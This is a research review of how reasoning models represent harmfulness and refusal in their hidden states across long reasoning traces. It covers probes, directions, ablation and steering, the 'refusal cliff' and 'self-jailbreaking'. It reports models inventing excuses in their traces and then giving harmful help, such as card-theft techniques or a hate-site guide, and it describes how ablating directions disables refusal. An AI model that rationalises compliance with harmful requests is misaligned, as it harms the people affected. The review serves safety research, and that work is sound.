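# Whether reasoning models keep recognising harm in their hidden states throughout a long reasoning trace

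## How a reasoning model's hidden states are read for signs of harm and refusal

A reasoning model is a language model that generates a long working text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers the user. The trace can run to thousands of tokens, which are words or word fragments. Developers train models this way because the extra text improves results in mathematics and programming. However, the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites findings that some reasoning models refuse harmful requests less often than the models they were made from.

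A reasoning model can write that a request is illegal and then fulfil it. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) describe a model that was asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model wrote in its trace that the request was problematic, then that the user might be a security professional testing defences, although the user had not suggested this. Its answer gave detailed techniques. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and in more than 85% of the cases they identified, the trace also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal.

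A reasoning trace can misdescribe the computation that produces the answer, so the written statement does not establish what happened inside the model. Researchers therefore examine the hidden states, the vectors of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. They try to answer a question that Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) ask in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, which is whether these models are unable to assess risk, or assess it well enough but fail to act on the assessment.

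### Recognition failure and action failure

Here, the "harmfulness signal" means whatever in the hidden states indicates that a request is harmful, whether or not the model refuses. "Recognise" means only that the hidden states for harmful requests differ in some consistent way from those for harmless ones, and implies nothing about awareness. An unsafe answer is a recognition failure if the signal is absent or has faded, and an action failure if the signal is present.

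When a model fulfils a harmful request, the two accounts predict different hidden states late in the trace. If the model failed to recognise the harm, its hidden states a few thousand tokens in should resemble those that harmless requests produce, perhaps after a stronger harm signal near the start. If it recognised the harm but failed to act on it, those states should still lie on the harmful side, about as far over as when the model refuses, and the difference between refusing and complying should appear elsewhere. That difference might appear in the refusal signal, meaning whatever in the hidden states indicates that the model is going to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* presents evidence that this signal is distinct from the harm signal.

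In practice, the two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart because a signal can weaken without vanishing. If the signal drops by half and the model complies, the model may have partly lost its recognition of harm, or the remaining signal may have been strong enough and the fault may lie later in the process. Measurement alone can't distinguish these cases. Researchers have to restore the signal to its original strength and see whether the model then refuses.

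### What the model generates, and in what order

In an ordinary chat model, the response directly follows the prompt, and its first token already begins a refusal ("Sorry, I can't") or a compliant answer ("Sure, I can"). Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that any decision to refuse must therefore occur at the boundary between prompt and response. A reasoning model first produces a reasoning trace, then a few fixed end-of-thinking tokens that close the trace and open the final answer, then the answer itself. It generates all of this one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. The model could therefore decide to refuse at the start of the trace, anywhere along it, or in the transition from trace to answer.

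The end-of-thinking tokens are useful to researchers because their wording hardly varies. In the middle of a trace, a token's hidden state reflects the sentence being written, and a sentence about explosives differs from one about bread in many ways besides harm. The end-of-thinking tokens are the same whether the request was about explosives or bread, so any difference in their hidden states must come from the earlier text.

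Traces also differ in length, so researchers usually rescale them before averaging. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) take 100 evenly spaced positions, numbered 0 to 99, from each trace. For a trace of τ tokens, position *t* is token number $1+\lfloor t(\tau-1)/99\rfloor$, so in a trace of 1,000 tokens, position 50 is token 505. This makes it harder to study long traces, because each position's average mixes tokens from different depths. Position 50 is about 150 tokens into a 300-token trace but about 3,000 tokens into a 6,000-token one. A curve over rescaled positions can therefore show that a signal dips in the middle of thinking, but not whether the dip depends on how many tokens the model has generated.

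### How far refusal training reaches

The way developers have taught chat models to refuse is a reason to expect problems deep in a reasoning trace. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained chat models with versions without safety training, token by token, along harmful answers. Their next-token predictions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less afterwards, so most of what safety training had changed was the start of the answer. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, the chat model Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The version without safety training gave harmful answers in 68.6% of cases. When the experimenters started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot", that fell to 2.1%, which made it nearly as safe as the chat model.

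Qi and colleagues trace this shallowness to the training data. People who write example responses do not naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse to continue. Later in training, the model is rewarded for responses it generates itself. If it already opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for what it would do after one. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, inserted the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer as though the model had written them, and refusal rates on a standard set of harmful requests fell from about 100% to below 10%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats it as known that safety training acts almost exclusively on the first few output tokens.

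A chat model can refuse by opening its reply with an apology, but a reasoning model's first token begins its trace. *First Token Matters* (2026) studies how that token is chosen by converting the hidden states at each layer into a ranking of possible next words. In the deep layers, "Okay" and "Alright" rise towards the top, whether or not the case ends in harmful instructions. The answer may start thousands of tokens later, after text quite unlike anything in a collection of short refusals. Refusal behaviour learned for the first line of a reply may not carry over to that point.

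Training on reasoning traces may weaken refusal. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems, either with long reasoning traces or with the same questions and worked solutions but no traces. Compliance with harmful requests rose far more after training with traces. Phrases that excuse the request, such as "for educational purposes", appeared in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training without traces, and 67.3% after training with them. The comparison is good evidence that the mathematics did not cause the increase. It is weaker evidence about how far refusal training extends, because the researchers deliberately started from models that had not yet been through the usual instruction and safety training.

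The argument also weakens as developers start to train the reasoning trace directly. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B learned to reason over safety policies in its trace, whereas no safety-specific training is documented for the small DeepSeek models that learned by imitating a larger one. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) lists several newer methods, including SafeChain, which trains on long safety-minded traces from a stronger model. A finding about one of the small DeepSeek models may therefore not hold for GPT-OSS-20B.

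A model can stop refusing even while its hidden states still signal harm. Zhang and colleagues could still detect harm in the hidden states 2,500 tokens into a harmful answer, provided they re-inserted the fixed tokens that normally open the model's turn and measured the hidden states there. Shallow training explains why a model might stop refusing, but not whether the model no longer recognises the harm or recognises it and fails to refuse.

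### Hidden states, probes and directions

Inside the model, each token's vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, leaving out a rescaling, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. The attention term comes from a set of attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier tokens. The MLP term comes from a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. For a long trace this division of labour matters a good deal. The hidden state at token 3,000 does not inherit the hidden state at token 2,999. If it carries information about the harmfulness of the prompt, attention heads have brought that information forward, either from the prompt or from something in the trace.

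To find such information, researchers most often train a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and predicts some property. The probe of Yin and colleagues is a logistic regression, which computes

$$P(\text{refusal}\mid h) = \sigma(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Training on labelled examples sets the probe's weights $W$ and offset $b$ and leaves the model under study unchanged. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The labels determine what the probe detects. Yin and colleagues labelled responses as refusals or normal replies, so their probe predicts refusal, and a high score is evidence about harm only to the extent that harm and refusal occur together.

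A second method, which needs no training, averages the hidden states for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts, then subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction, a vector along which the two groups differ, which researchers usually scale to length one. The projection of a hidden state is a single number that measures how far the state extends along this direction.

Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the procedure. Suppose harmful prompts average (3, 1) and harmless ones average (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the direction is (1, 0), and the midpoint between the groups along it is 2. A new state (2.5, 4) projects to 2.5, which is above the midpoint, so it is classified as harmful. The projection ignores the second coordinate, but 4 is far from the average of 1 in both groups, so the classification might deserve less trust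 than the 2.5 suggests. A logistic probe with weights (2, 0) and offset −4 has the same boundary and gives this state a probability of about 0.73 of being harmful.

On real data, a trained probe and the difference of means can give different directions, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found in the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B. The refusals in that study were admissions of ignorance, and nearly all began "As of my knowledge cutoff". The words most aligned with the probe's direction were variants of "as", so the probe had detected the opening that the model was about to write. The difference of means reflected both that opening and the topic of the question.

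Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden states while the model generates, to see whether its behaviour changes. In the example, adding −1.5 times the direction moves (2.5, 4) to (1, 4), which now reads as harmless. Ablation removes the direction altogether by subtracting each state's own projection:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x,$$

with $\hat r$ the direction at length one. That turns (2.5, 4) into (0, 4). Zero is not a neutral value here, since even the harmless average sits at 1, and an ablated state may lie somewhere that ordinary text would never put it.

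Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made much of this toolkit standard with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a study of 13 open chat models without reasoning traces. In each model they found one direction that governed refusal, using the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts. Ablating the direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), though Yamaguchi and colleagues found that it works less cleanly in reasoning models. Arditi and colleagues could reasonably name the direction for refusal because their models refused nearly everything harmful. When a model often complies with harmful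 requests, comparing harmful with harmless prompts is no longer the same as comparing refusal with compliance.

### Scoring a probe with AUROC

Studies commonly report how well a probe separates two groups as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the probe scores a random member of one group, such as harmful requests, higher than a random member of the other, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, while a probe that gives every input the same score gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

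Suppose three harmful requests project to 3.2, 2.5 and 1.6, and three harmless ones to 1.9, 1.1 and 0.8. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) derives that when the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC equals $\Phi(\delta/\sqrt2)$, where δ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of one standard deviation gives 0.76, and a gap of two gives 0.92, so the groups can overlap noticeably even when the AUROC sounds high.

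AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't detect a shift that changes them all equally. If hidden states drifted during a long trace and all six projections above fell by 1, the AUROC would still be 0.89, but only one of the three harmful requests would be classified as harmful with the old midpoint of 2 as the cutoff. The average projection can therefore fall while the two groups remain as distinct as before. Such a shift could still affect the model if later layers respond to the size of the projection, so a claim that the signal "fades" needs both the average projection and the AUROC.

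### Present is not the same as used

The most serious limitation of probes, known for years, is that they may find information the model does not use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that early work assumed the model did use it. Researchers train the probe on frozen hidden states after developers have trained the model, so nothing in the procedure connects the probe's success to the model's output. Belinkov cites an experiment in which a certain property was made useless for the task in the training data, yet probes could still learn to predict that property from the trained model's states.

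Models can also fail to use information in their hidden states when they make ordinary errors. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials in which a model output the wrong candidate value. In one setting, a probe on the final layer's hidden states recovered the correct value in 73.9% of these trials, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

If a probe detects harm in the hidden states but the model does not refuse, the cause may be an action failure, or the probe may have learned an incidental feature of the requests. For example, requests about explosives contain words that requests about bread do not, so a classifier can separate the two groups by vocabulary even if the model makes no use of harmfulness anywhere. To show that the model recognised harm but did not act on it, a study must use steering or ablation to show that the same signal drives refusal in other cases.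 Even a successful intervention identifies one route to refusal, and there may be others. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction which can steer a model towards or away from refusal need not be the model's only or complete representation of it.

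## The view that harm is recognised throughout and refusal is suppressed at the end

Yin and colleagues explain many unsafe answers as action failures. In their account, the hidden states of a poorly aligned reasoning model lean towards refusal for most of the trace, but a few attention heads suppress this tendency just before the answer begins. They call the sudden drop in refusal the refusal cliff. If the account is right, such a model already has most of what it needs to refuse, and a small repair could make it much safer.

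They first use a probe to track refusal token by token. They then cut traces short to see whether the drop in refusal depends on the reasoning, and switch off attention heads to see whether the model refuses more.

### The refusal probe

Yin and colleagues call the output of their logistic-regression probe the refusal score. For training, they collected refusals to harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and normal replies to harmless prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. They counted a response as a refusal if its first 32 tokens contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". They ran each prompt, with its trace and end-of-thinking tokens, through the reasoning model and kept only the last-layer hidden state of the final token. The probe therefore learned to predict, from the last state before the answer, whether a refusal or a normal reply would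 follow.

After five passes through 256 training examples, the probe reached an average accuracy above 95% on held-out examples. It also generalised well to JailbreakBench, a separate set of harmful requests. The 256 examples fit in one batch, so five passes allowed only about five weight updates. A probe that learns this quickly probably has an easy task. In the training data, every refusal followed a harmful request and every normal reply followed a harmless one, so a high score could reflect either the harmfulness of the request or the coming refusal. This also means the data contained no harmful requests that the model had fulfilled, which are the cases the probe is meant to explain.

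Yin and colleagues studied ten open models. QwQ, Skywork-OR1, Hermes4, Qwen3-Thinking and Phi-4-Reasoning learned to reason through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The other five learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning traces. Three of these are distilled DeepSeek models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and two are RealSafe models, which are DeepSeek models with added safety training.

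The researchers scored every token from the start of the prompt to the end of thinking, then rescaled the positions to run from 0 to 100. Differences in length can blur events in the middle of the curve, but position 100 is always the final token, so a drop at the very end lines up across traces. The drop looks narrow on this scale because each step in a 2,000-token sequence covers 20 tokens, and the end-of-thinking tokens fill only part of the last step.

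### The plateau and the cliff

On harmful requests, the average refusal score in the poorly aligned models rises gradually, levels off, and then falls abruptly over the end-of-thinking tokens, after the model has finished reasoning. Yin and colleagues saw no such fall on harmless requests, whose traces end with the same tokens, so the tokens alone do not seem to cause it. That comparison is fairly weak, though, because refusal scores on harmless requests are already low and have little room to fall.

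Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did better on the safety tests, show little or no drop, and their scores may even rise as thinking ends. During the plateau, the poorly aligned models score about as high as well-aligned models from the same family, and the two groups differ mainly in the last few tokens. This is the main evidence for action failure, because models that failed to recognise harm should have lower plateaus than the safer ones.

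The probe's scores are less reliable on the plateau than at the drop. The probe was trained on the final token, so a low score there is probably accurate, though unsurprising, since the model is about to comply. The argument depends on the plateau, where the scores come from tokens in the middle of the trace. The probe's training data contained no such tokens, and a logistic regression assigns a probability to any vector, however unfamiliar. Yin and colleagues also plot the average score on ordinary prompts, which is a useful check because an error caused by position alone should raise that score too.

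Ri and colleagues describe their results as complementary to the cliff. They found that traces ending in refusal and those ending in compliance are harder to tell apart in the middle of thinking than at the start or the end, as one would expect if both kinds have a similar plateau.

Yin and colleagues show that the drop is larger in deeper layers of the distilled 7B and 8B models. This is consistent with a mechanism that acts late in the network. However, they describe only one probe, trained on the last layer. If they also used it on earlier layers, its weights would fit those layers less well, and the drop might look smaller there for that reason alone.

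Whether a model counts as well aligned also depends on the test. In *First Token Matters*, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 1.2% of AdvBench requests but 39.8% of WildJailbreak requests, which are often disguised. On 2,500 difficult prompts, Ri and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B complied 86.9% of the time and Phi-4-Reasoning 47.3%. Models from the families with little or no cliff can therefore still comply often. It would be useful to know whether a cliff appears when they do. If it does not, suppression at the end of thinking cannot be the general cause of unsafe answers.

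### Cutting the thinking short

Yin and colleagues tested whether the drop depends on the reasoning by cutting traces at earlier and earlier points and inserting the end-of-thinking tokens, which forces the model to answer at once. With less thinking, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often.

The drop is smaller when the same end-of-thinking tokens follow a shortened trace, so these tokens alone cannot explain it. Something in the longer trace must contribute, perhaps an excuse for the request or a plan for the answer, which attention heads then carry forward to the last tokens. *When Thinking Backfires* gives separate evidence for such a link. It reports that certain attention heads attend less to the trace, and that this limits rationalisation and allows the model to refuse.

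The clipping result complicates the idea that the problem arises only at the end. The suppression may take effect there, but its strength depends on what the model generated earlier. If a model had reasoned its way into complying, cutting its reasoning short could also make the drop smaller.

Reasoning can also support refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered the distilled 8B model away from refusing. They reversed 39% of its refusals when they kept the trace fixed and 70% when they removed it, so the trace was supporting the refusal in those cases. This is compatible with the clipping result because Yang and colleagues started from requests that the model refused, whereas the clipping experiment covers harmful requests in general, many of which the model would have fulfilled. A trace may strengthen whichever outcome it leads towards.

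The effect also varies between models. Ri and colleagues compared answers with thinking on and off. Thinking moved Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning towards compliance, but it moved GPT-OSS-20B towards refusal.

### Scoring the attention heads

Yin and colleagues examined the attention heads to find the cause of the drop. The end-of-thinking tokens are worded the same for every request, so any difference between requests at those positions must have come through attention.

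They scored each head at the position where the drop occurs. First they isolated the head's output vector, $o_{i,h}$, for head $h$ in layer $i$. They then set the outputs of all other heads in that layer to zero and multiplied by the layer's output matrix. This projects the head's output into the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds. The result, $\Delta h_{i,h}$, is the vector that this head alone contributes to the hidden state. Finally they applied the probe's weights and offset:

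$$s_{i,h} = W^{\top}\Delta h_{i,h} + b.$$

The score omits the function σ, so it is not a probability and can take any value. The offset $b$ shifts every head's score by the same amount, so it does not affect the heads' ranking.

The earlier two-coordinate example, with weights (2, 0) and offset −4, illustrates the score. Suppose the hidden state is (2.5, 4) without the contributions of two heads. One head adds (0.3, 1) and the other adds (−0.8, 0.2). Multiplying these contributions by the weights gives 0.6 for the first head and −1.6 for the second, so the first pushes towards refusal and the second pushes against it. With both heads active, the state is (2, 5.2) and the probe gives a refusal probability of 0.5. Without the second head, the first coordinate is 2.8 and the probability rises to about 0.83.

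The score measures only what a head adds directly to the final hidden state. It doesn't include any effect that a head in an early layer has by changing what later layers compute.

Most attention heads had little effect on the refusal score, but a small fraction, scattered across the deeper layers, lowered it strongly. Yin and colleagues called these refusal suppression heads.

### Switching the heads off

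A negative score means that, according to the probe, a head's output points away from refusal. Yin and colleagues tested whether such heads affect behaviour by setting their outputs to zero. They also rescaled the attention output to keep its size stable, because removing many heads can make the generated text collapse.

Switching off 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score at the last token. Switching off 3%, or about 31 heads in a model with 1,024, brought the share of harmful outputs below 10%. The unmodified 7B model gave harmful answers to 31.2% of JailbreakBench requests and 38.0% of WildJailbreak requests. For the unmodified 8B model, the figures were 32.0% and 19.0%.

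The fall in harmful outputs is better evidence than the higher refusal score. Yin and colleagues chose these heads because they lowered the refusal score, so removing them should raise it almost automatically. A separate classifier, LlamaGuard-4, scored the outputs for harm. The fall in harmful outputs shows that the heads influence whether these models comply, and that a model can become much safer without learning anything new. This makes it unlikely that the models lack any ability to refuse.

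The experiment does not show when the heads have their effect. The ablation equation scales a head's output at every position, so switching the heads off during generation may also change the trace. Harmful outputs could then become less common because the new reasoning leads to a refusal, even if suppression at the end-of-thinking tokens matters little. A more precise test would keep the original trace and switch the heads off only at those final tokens.

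Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that this distinction matters. Their steering reversed 94% of refusals when the model regenerated its trace while being steered, compared with 39% when the trace stayed fixed. They steered the model towards compliance, so the numbers do not apply directly here, but much of the effect of changing hidden states can evidently pass through the text of the trace.

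It is also unclear how selective the ablation is. A model that refused every request would produce no harmful outputs, so a low rate of them cannot show whether the altered model still answers harmless questions. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads would help show whether the improvement comes from disabling these particular heads or from general disruption.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the method. A single hidden-state vector combines directions for many tasks (superposition), so an intervention aimed at refusal can damage unrelated abilities. Other parts of a model also partly compensate for a missing component (self-repair), so an ablation may understate how much that component normally contributes. They also studied mainly attention heads and left the MLP layers largely unexamined.

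### Later evidence on heads and noisy probes

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the focus on attention heads is a serious limitation. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measured how strongly a model's components contribute to refusal. These contributions were stronger at the first visible token of the answer in all eight combinations of model and measurement, whether thinking was on or off. The start of the answer therefore matters for refusal even when the model generates no trace. In the models with a cliff, attention heads may oppose this normal strengthening, but it may also be missing from the MLP layers, and scoring the heads alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

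*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) searched for a small set of attention heads responsible for refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model without reasoning traces. Switching off any one of its 336 heads left the refusal rate unchanged, although a check confirmed that the ablation changed the model's next-token predictions. This result is compatible with that of Yin and colleagues, who studied reasoning models and removed groups of heads that oppose refusal. But it shows that refusal can survive the loss of a single head, so a head's individual score may not reliably predict the effect of removing it.

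Another concern is that probe scores for single tokens are noisy. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, trained harmfulness probes on seven reasoning models, including the distilled 8B model. When the probes scored one token at a time, the predicted probability changed by 0.26 on average from each token to the next. Probes that used only the last token reached an average AUROC of 0.72 for predicting harmful answers, compared with 0.925 for probes that used the strongest activations across the sequence. The gap was smaller when the researchers trained probes on the models' own traces and labelled the resulting answers; for the distilled 8B model, for example, the AUROC was 0.833 with the last token and 0.971 with the whole sequence.

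Noise of this kind is unlikely to produce the average cliff, because random changes should cancel out over many traces rather than produce a consistent drop at the same few tokens. It is a bigger problem for judging a single trace, as Yin and colleagues do when they select safety-training examples by the size of each trace's drop.

### A rival drop at the first token

*First Token Matters* also attributes unsafe answers to a failure to act on recognised harm, but places the loss of refusal at the start of the trace. It tested the distilled 7B, 8B and 14B models, which Yin and colleagues also studied. The researchers derived refusal directions from attention heads in chat models of the same families, then measured the reasoning models' average projection onto them across all layers. While the reasoning models processed a harmful prompt, their projections stayed partly in line with those of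 the chat models, but they fell sharply at the first generated token.

To test whether this early drop matters, the experimenters forced the trace to begin with the word "Safety". On StrongReject, another set of harmful requests, the harmful compliance rate fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model. Adding the refusal direction to the hidden states at the first token alone also reduced the rates, to 7.4% and 15.0%.

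The two drops can coexist. Yin and colleagues' curve rises before it plateaus, so refusal could be weak at the start, recover during thinking and fall again at the end. Still, changing one word at the beginning prevented most of the 8B model's harmful answers with every attention head left in place, so the suppression heads at the end do not force the model to comply regardless of its reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that, for some prompts, the first sentence of this model's trace largely determined whether it refused.

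The early drop has its own weakness as an explanation, since it also appears on harmless requests in the 8B model.

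## The view that the model argues itself out of seeing the harm

Yong and Bach place the failure during the reasoning. In their account, the model at first recognises that a request is harmful, then writes an excuse for it, which lowers the harmfulness signal and makes the model more likely to comply. If they are right, the model answers unsafely because its own reasoning has stopped it from recognising the harm, and the harmfulness signal should fall partway through the trace.

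### Excuses that the user never gave

Self-jailbreaking occurs when a model's reasoning overrides its safety training even though the user supplied no trick or excuse. The trace that recast a would-be credit card thief as a security tester is typical. Other traces include assumptions that the question is hypothetical, that it is for a story or a class, that complying might do some good, or that a legal exception might apply.

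Yong and Bach tested nine reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the 313 harmful prompts of StrongReject. The reasoning models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95% of the prompts, while the models they were built from did so for fewer than 5%. GPT-5 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and anything above 1 counted as harmful, even a mostly unhelpful answer with one usable detail. This low threshold may help explain why the rates are higher than those *First Token Matters* reports for two of the same models on the same benchmark.

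The experiments fixed thinking at 500 tokens, a fairly short trace, so they could not show whether the signal fades after thousands of tokens.

GPT-5 also searched the traces for self-jailbreaking sentences. The researchers checked its results against 250 traces they had labelled by hand. Of the traces GPT-5 flagged, 93.9% contained such a sentence, and it found 93.0% of the traces that had one. The models do not seem to have copied the excuses from their training data. One family, s1.1, learned to reason from only 1,000 science and puzzle problems, and Yong and Bach found none of the usual phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in that training data.

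The excuses can also weaken refusal when they appear in the prompt. Yong and Bach added self-jailbreaking sentences from the model s1.1-7B to harmful prompts, and this overcame the refusals of the chat model that s1.1-7B was built on and of models from other families. However, a model may treat an excuse from the user differently from one in its own trace.

### Evidence that the models still know what is harmful

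Yong and Bach argue that training on mathematics or code did not erase the models' knowledge of harm. Part of their evidence is that more than 85% of self-jailbreaking traces contain a statement of the harm. They also asked the models whether each StrongReject prompt was safe or unsafe, by adding the question to the prompt. The models answered "unsafe" for 95–99% of the prompts.

Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. GPT-5's instructions defined self-jailbreaking as when the model "clearly understands that the request is harmful" and still rationalises. This made traces with no sign of recognition less likely to be counted, which partly explains the 85%. The direct question was asked only about harmful prompts, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. Asking it about harmless prompts as well would show whether the models can tell the difference.

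### Two directions from opposite instructions

Yong and Bach focused their hidden-state analysis on s1.1-7B and computed two directions, one for compliance and one for perceived harmfulness. They used 100 questions from XSTest, which tests for over-refusal with questions such as how to kill a Python process. They combined these with five pairs of opposite system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message). For compliance, one prompt in each pair told the model always to help and the other told it always to decline. For harmfulness, the model had to classify each question, and one prompt told it to classify every request as harmful while the other told it to classify every request as benign.

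The researchers kept only the responses that followed the instruction. At each layer they averaged the hidden states over the response tokens and subtracted one group's average from the other's.

Both groups start from the same questions, which largely avoids the problem that requests about explosives and bread use different words. But the responses differ in the label the model writes, so the harmfulness direction may partly reflect writing "unsafe" instead of "safe", whatever the request.

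The two directions are at least distinct. Their average cosine similarity is about 0.1, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. When Yong and Bach asked the model to classify a harmful request, steering against compliance made it reply that it could not assist, while steering against perceived harmfulness made it reply that the request was safe.

The projection score at layer $\ell$ is

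$$\frac{\langle h_\ell, v_\ell\rangle}{\lVert V\rVert},$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at the last token of a sentence, $v_\ell$ is the direction at that layer, and $V$ is all the layers' directions joined into one long vector. Since the divisor is the same at every layer, layers with a longer direction vector weigh more in an average across layers.

### One trace, sentence by sentence

Yong and Bach followed one 26-sentence trace. The user had asked how to create a website promoting white supremacy. After each sentence, the researchers computed how far the two projections had moved, averaged across layers.

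The model first plans the task, then notes that promoting hate is illegal in many places. In the next sentence it proposes a mock website for educational purposes, and perceived harmfulness drops. Later it supposes that the user is curious or wants material for a story, then that the user may be a student researching extremism, and compliance rises. Perceived harmfulness drops markedly again near the end, when the model concludes that such a site should exist only for education, satire or parody. In its answer, the model calls the website illegal and unethical, then gives a step-by-step guide to building it.

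The model keeps mentioning the harm in its trace while the projection falls. In the sentence just before that late drop, it warns that creating such a site can lead to imprisonment. If the projection tracks recognition, the model recognises the harm less in its hidden states while still stating it plainly in the text.

Yong and Bach interpret the sign of the score inconsistently. When they discuss this trace, they take negative values to mean that the model recognises the harm, and describe the values as becoming "less negative" as recognition weakens. In the rest of their analysis, a negative value means less perceived harm. The second reading must be right, because the positive side of the direction comes from responses that classify requests as unsafe.

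The score's level is a bigger problem than the wording. Before thinking starts, the StrongReject prompts score negative, as though they were safe, if the direction is computed from response tokens, but strongly positive if it is computed from prompt tokens. Both versions show similar drops at the two sentences described above, so changes in the score are more trustworthy than its level. But we need the level to tell the two kinds of failure apart. If the score falls from strongly harmful to mildly harmful, the request is still on the harmful side, and the model may have complied despite recognising the harm.

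### Replacing the excuse

A sentence might coincide with a drop without causing it. To test this, Yong and Bach paused generation whenever GPT-5 flagged a sentence as self-jailbreaking, and had the model regenerate that sentence until GPT-5 no longer flagged it. Both versions follow the same text, so any difference between them must come from the sentence.

Across 102 instances that the researchers annotated by hand, self-jailbreaking sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The regenerated sentences changed them by −0.2 and +0.1, both within the reported margins of error around zero. All six types of excuse showed the same pattern. Assuming benign intent lowered perceived harmfulness most, by 4.1, and speculating about legal exceptions lowered it least, by 1.9.

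This is the best evidence for the account. A different sentence at the same point leaves the score almost unchanged, which counts against the idea that the score falls merely because the trace is getting longer.

The meaning of the drop is less clear. The hidden state at the end of a sentence reflects what the sentence is about, so a sentence about an innocuous subject, such as students or stories, may score as less harmful even if the model's assessment of the request has not changed. Replacing the sentence removes both the innocuous subject and the excuse, so it does not separate their effects. A stricter control would mention students or stories without excusing the request. Researchers could also insert the same tokens after every sentence and measure the hidden state there, as Zhang and colleagues did in long harmful answers.

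The comparison also covers only scores, so it does not show how often the model refuses once the excuse is gone. Ri and colleagues found that most changes of stance in a trace leave the outcome unchanged.

### Turning perceived harmfulness back up

Yong and Bach then tested the effect on behaviour by adding the perceived-harmfulness direction to the hidden states at every layer, starting just after a self-jailbreaking sentence. Without this steering, about 90% of the answers outlined how to carry out the request. Refusals became more common as they increased the steering strength. In the website example, the steered model wrote that the user might be planning illegal activities, and then refused.

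An excuse therefore doesn't commit the model to an unsafe answer. It is harder to tell whether the model complied because its harmfulness signal had dropped. Steering against the compliance direction also restored refusals, so raising perceived harmfulness is not the only remedy. Strong enough steering might also cause a refusal whether or not the signal had fallen, since Arditi and colleagues made a chat model refuse even to discuss the benefits of yoga.

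The cleanest test would add back exactly what the excuse had removed. Yong and Bach tried something close to this by setting the steering strength at each layer to that layer's projection score with its sign reversed, so a score of −0.8 gave a strength of +0.8. They then reduced the strengths to a tenth to keep the text fluent. These strengths depend on the whole score rather than on the change the excuse caused, and the score's level is the part that varies with the choice of tokens. They also give only one worked example of this version and no refusal rate.

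### A direction borrowed from another model

Yong and Bach computed the directions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model that was fine-tuned to make s1.1-7B, because it followed the contrasting system prompts better than s1.1-7B did. That fine-tuning, on 1,000 examples, could have changed what the directions mean.

The steering result suggests that they still work. *First Token Matters* found something similar across a larger training gap, using refusal directions from chat models to steer the distilled DeepSeek models. On JailbreakBench, the 8B model complied with 45% of harmful requests without steering, 75% when steered away from refusal and 21% when steered towards it. For the 7B model, the rates were 59%, 87% and 27%.

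Directions do not always transfer so well. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Directions for truthfulness carried over, but refusal directions from the earlier models had limited effect in the later ones. Models usually learn to refuse during this training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through it, so the borrowed direction is more likely to transfer here.

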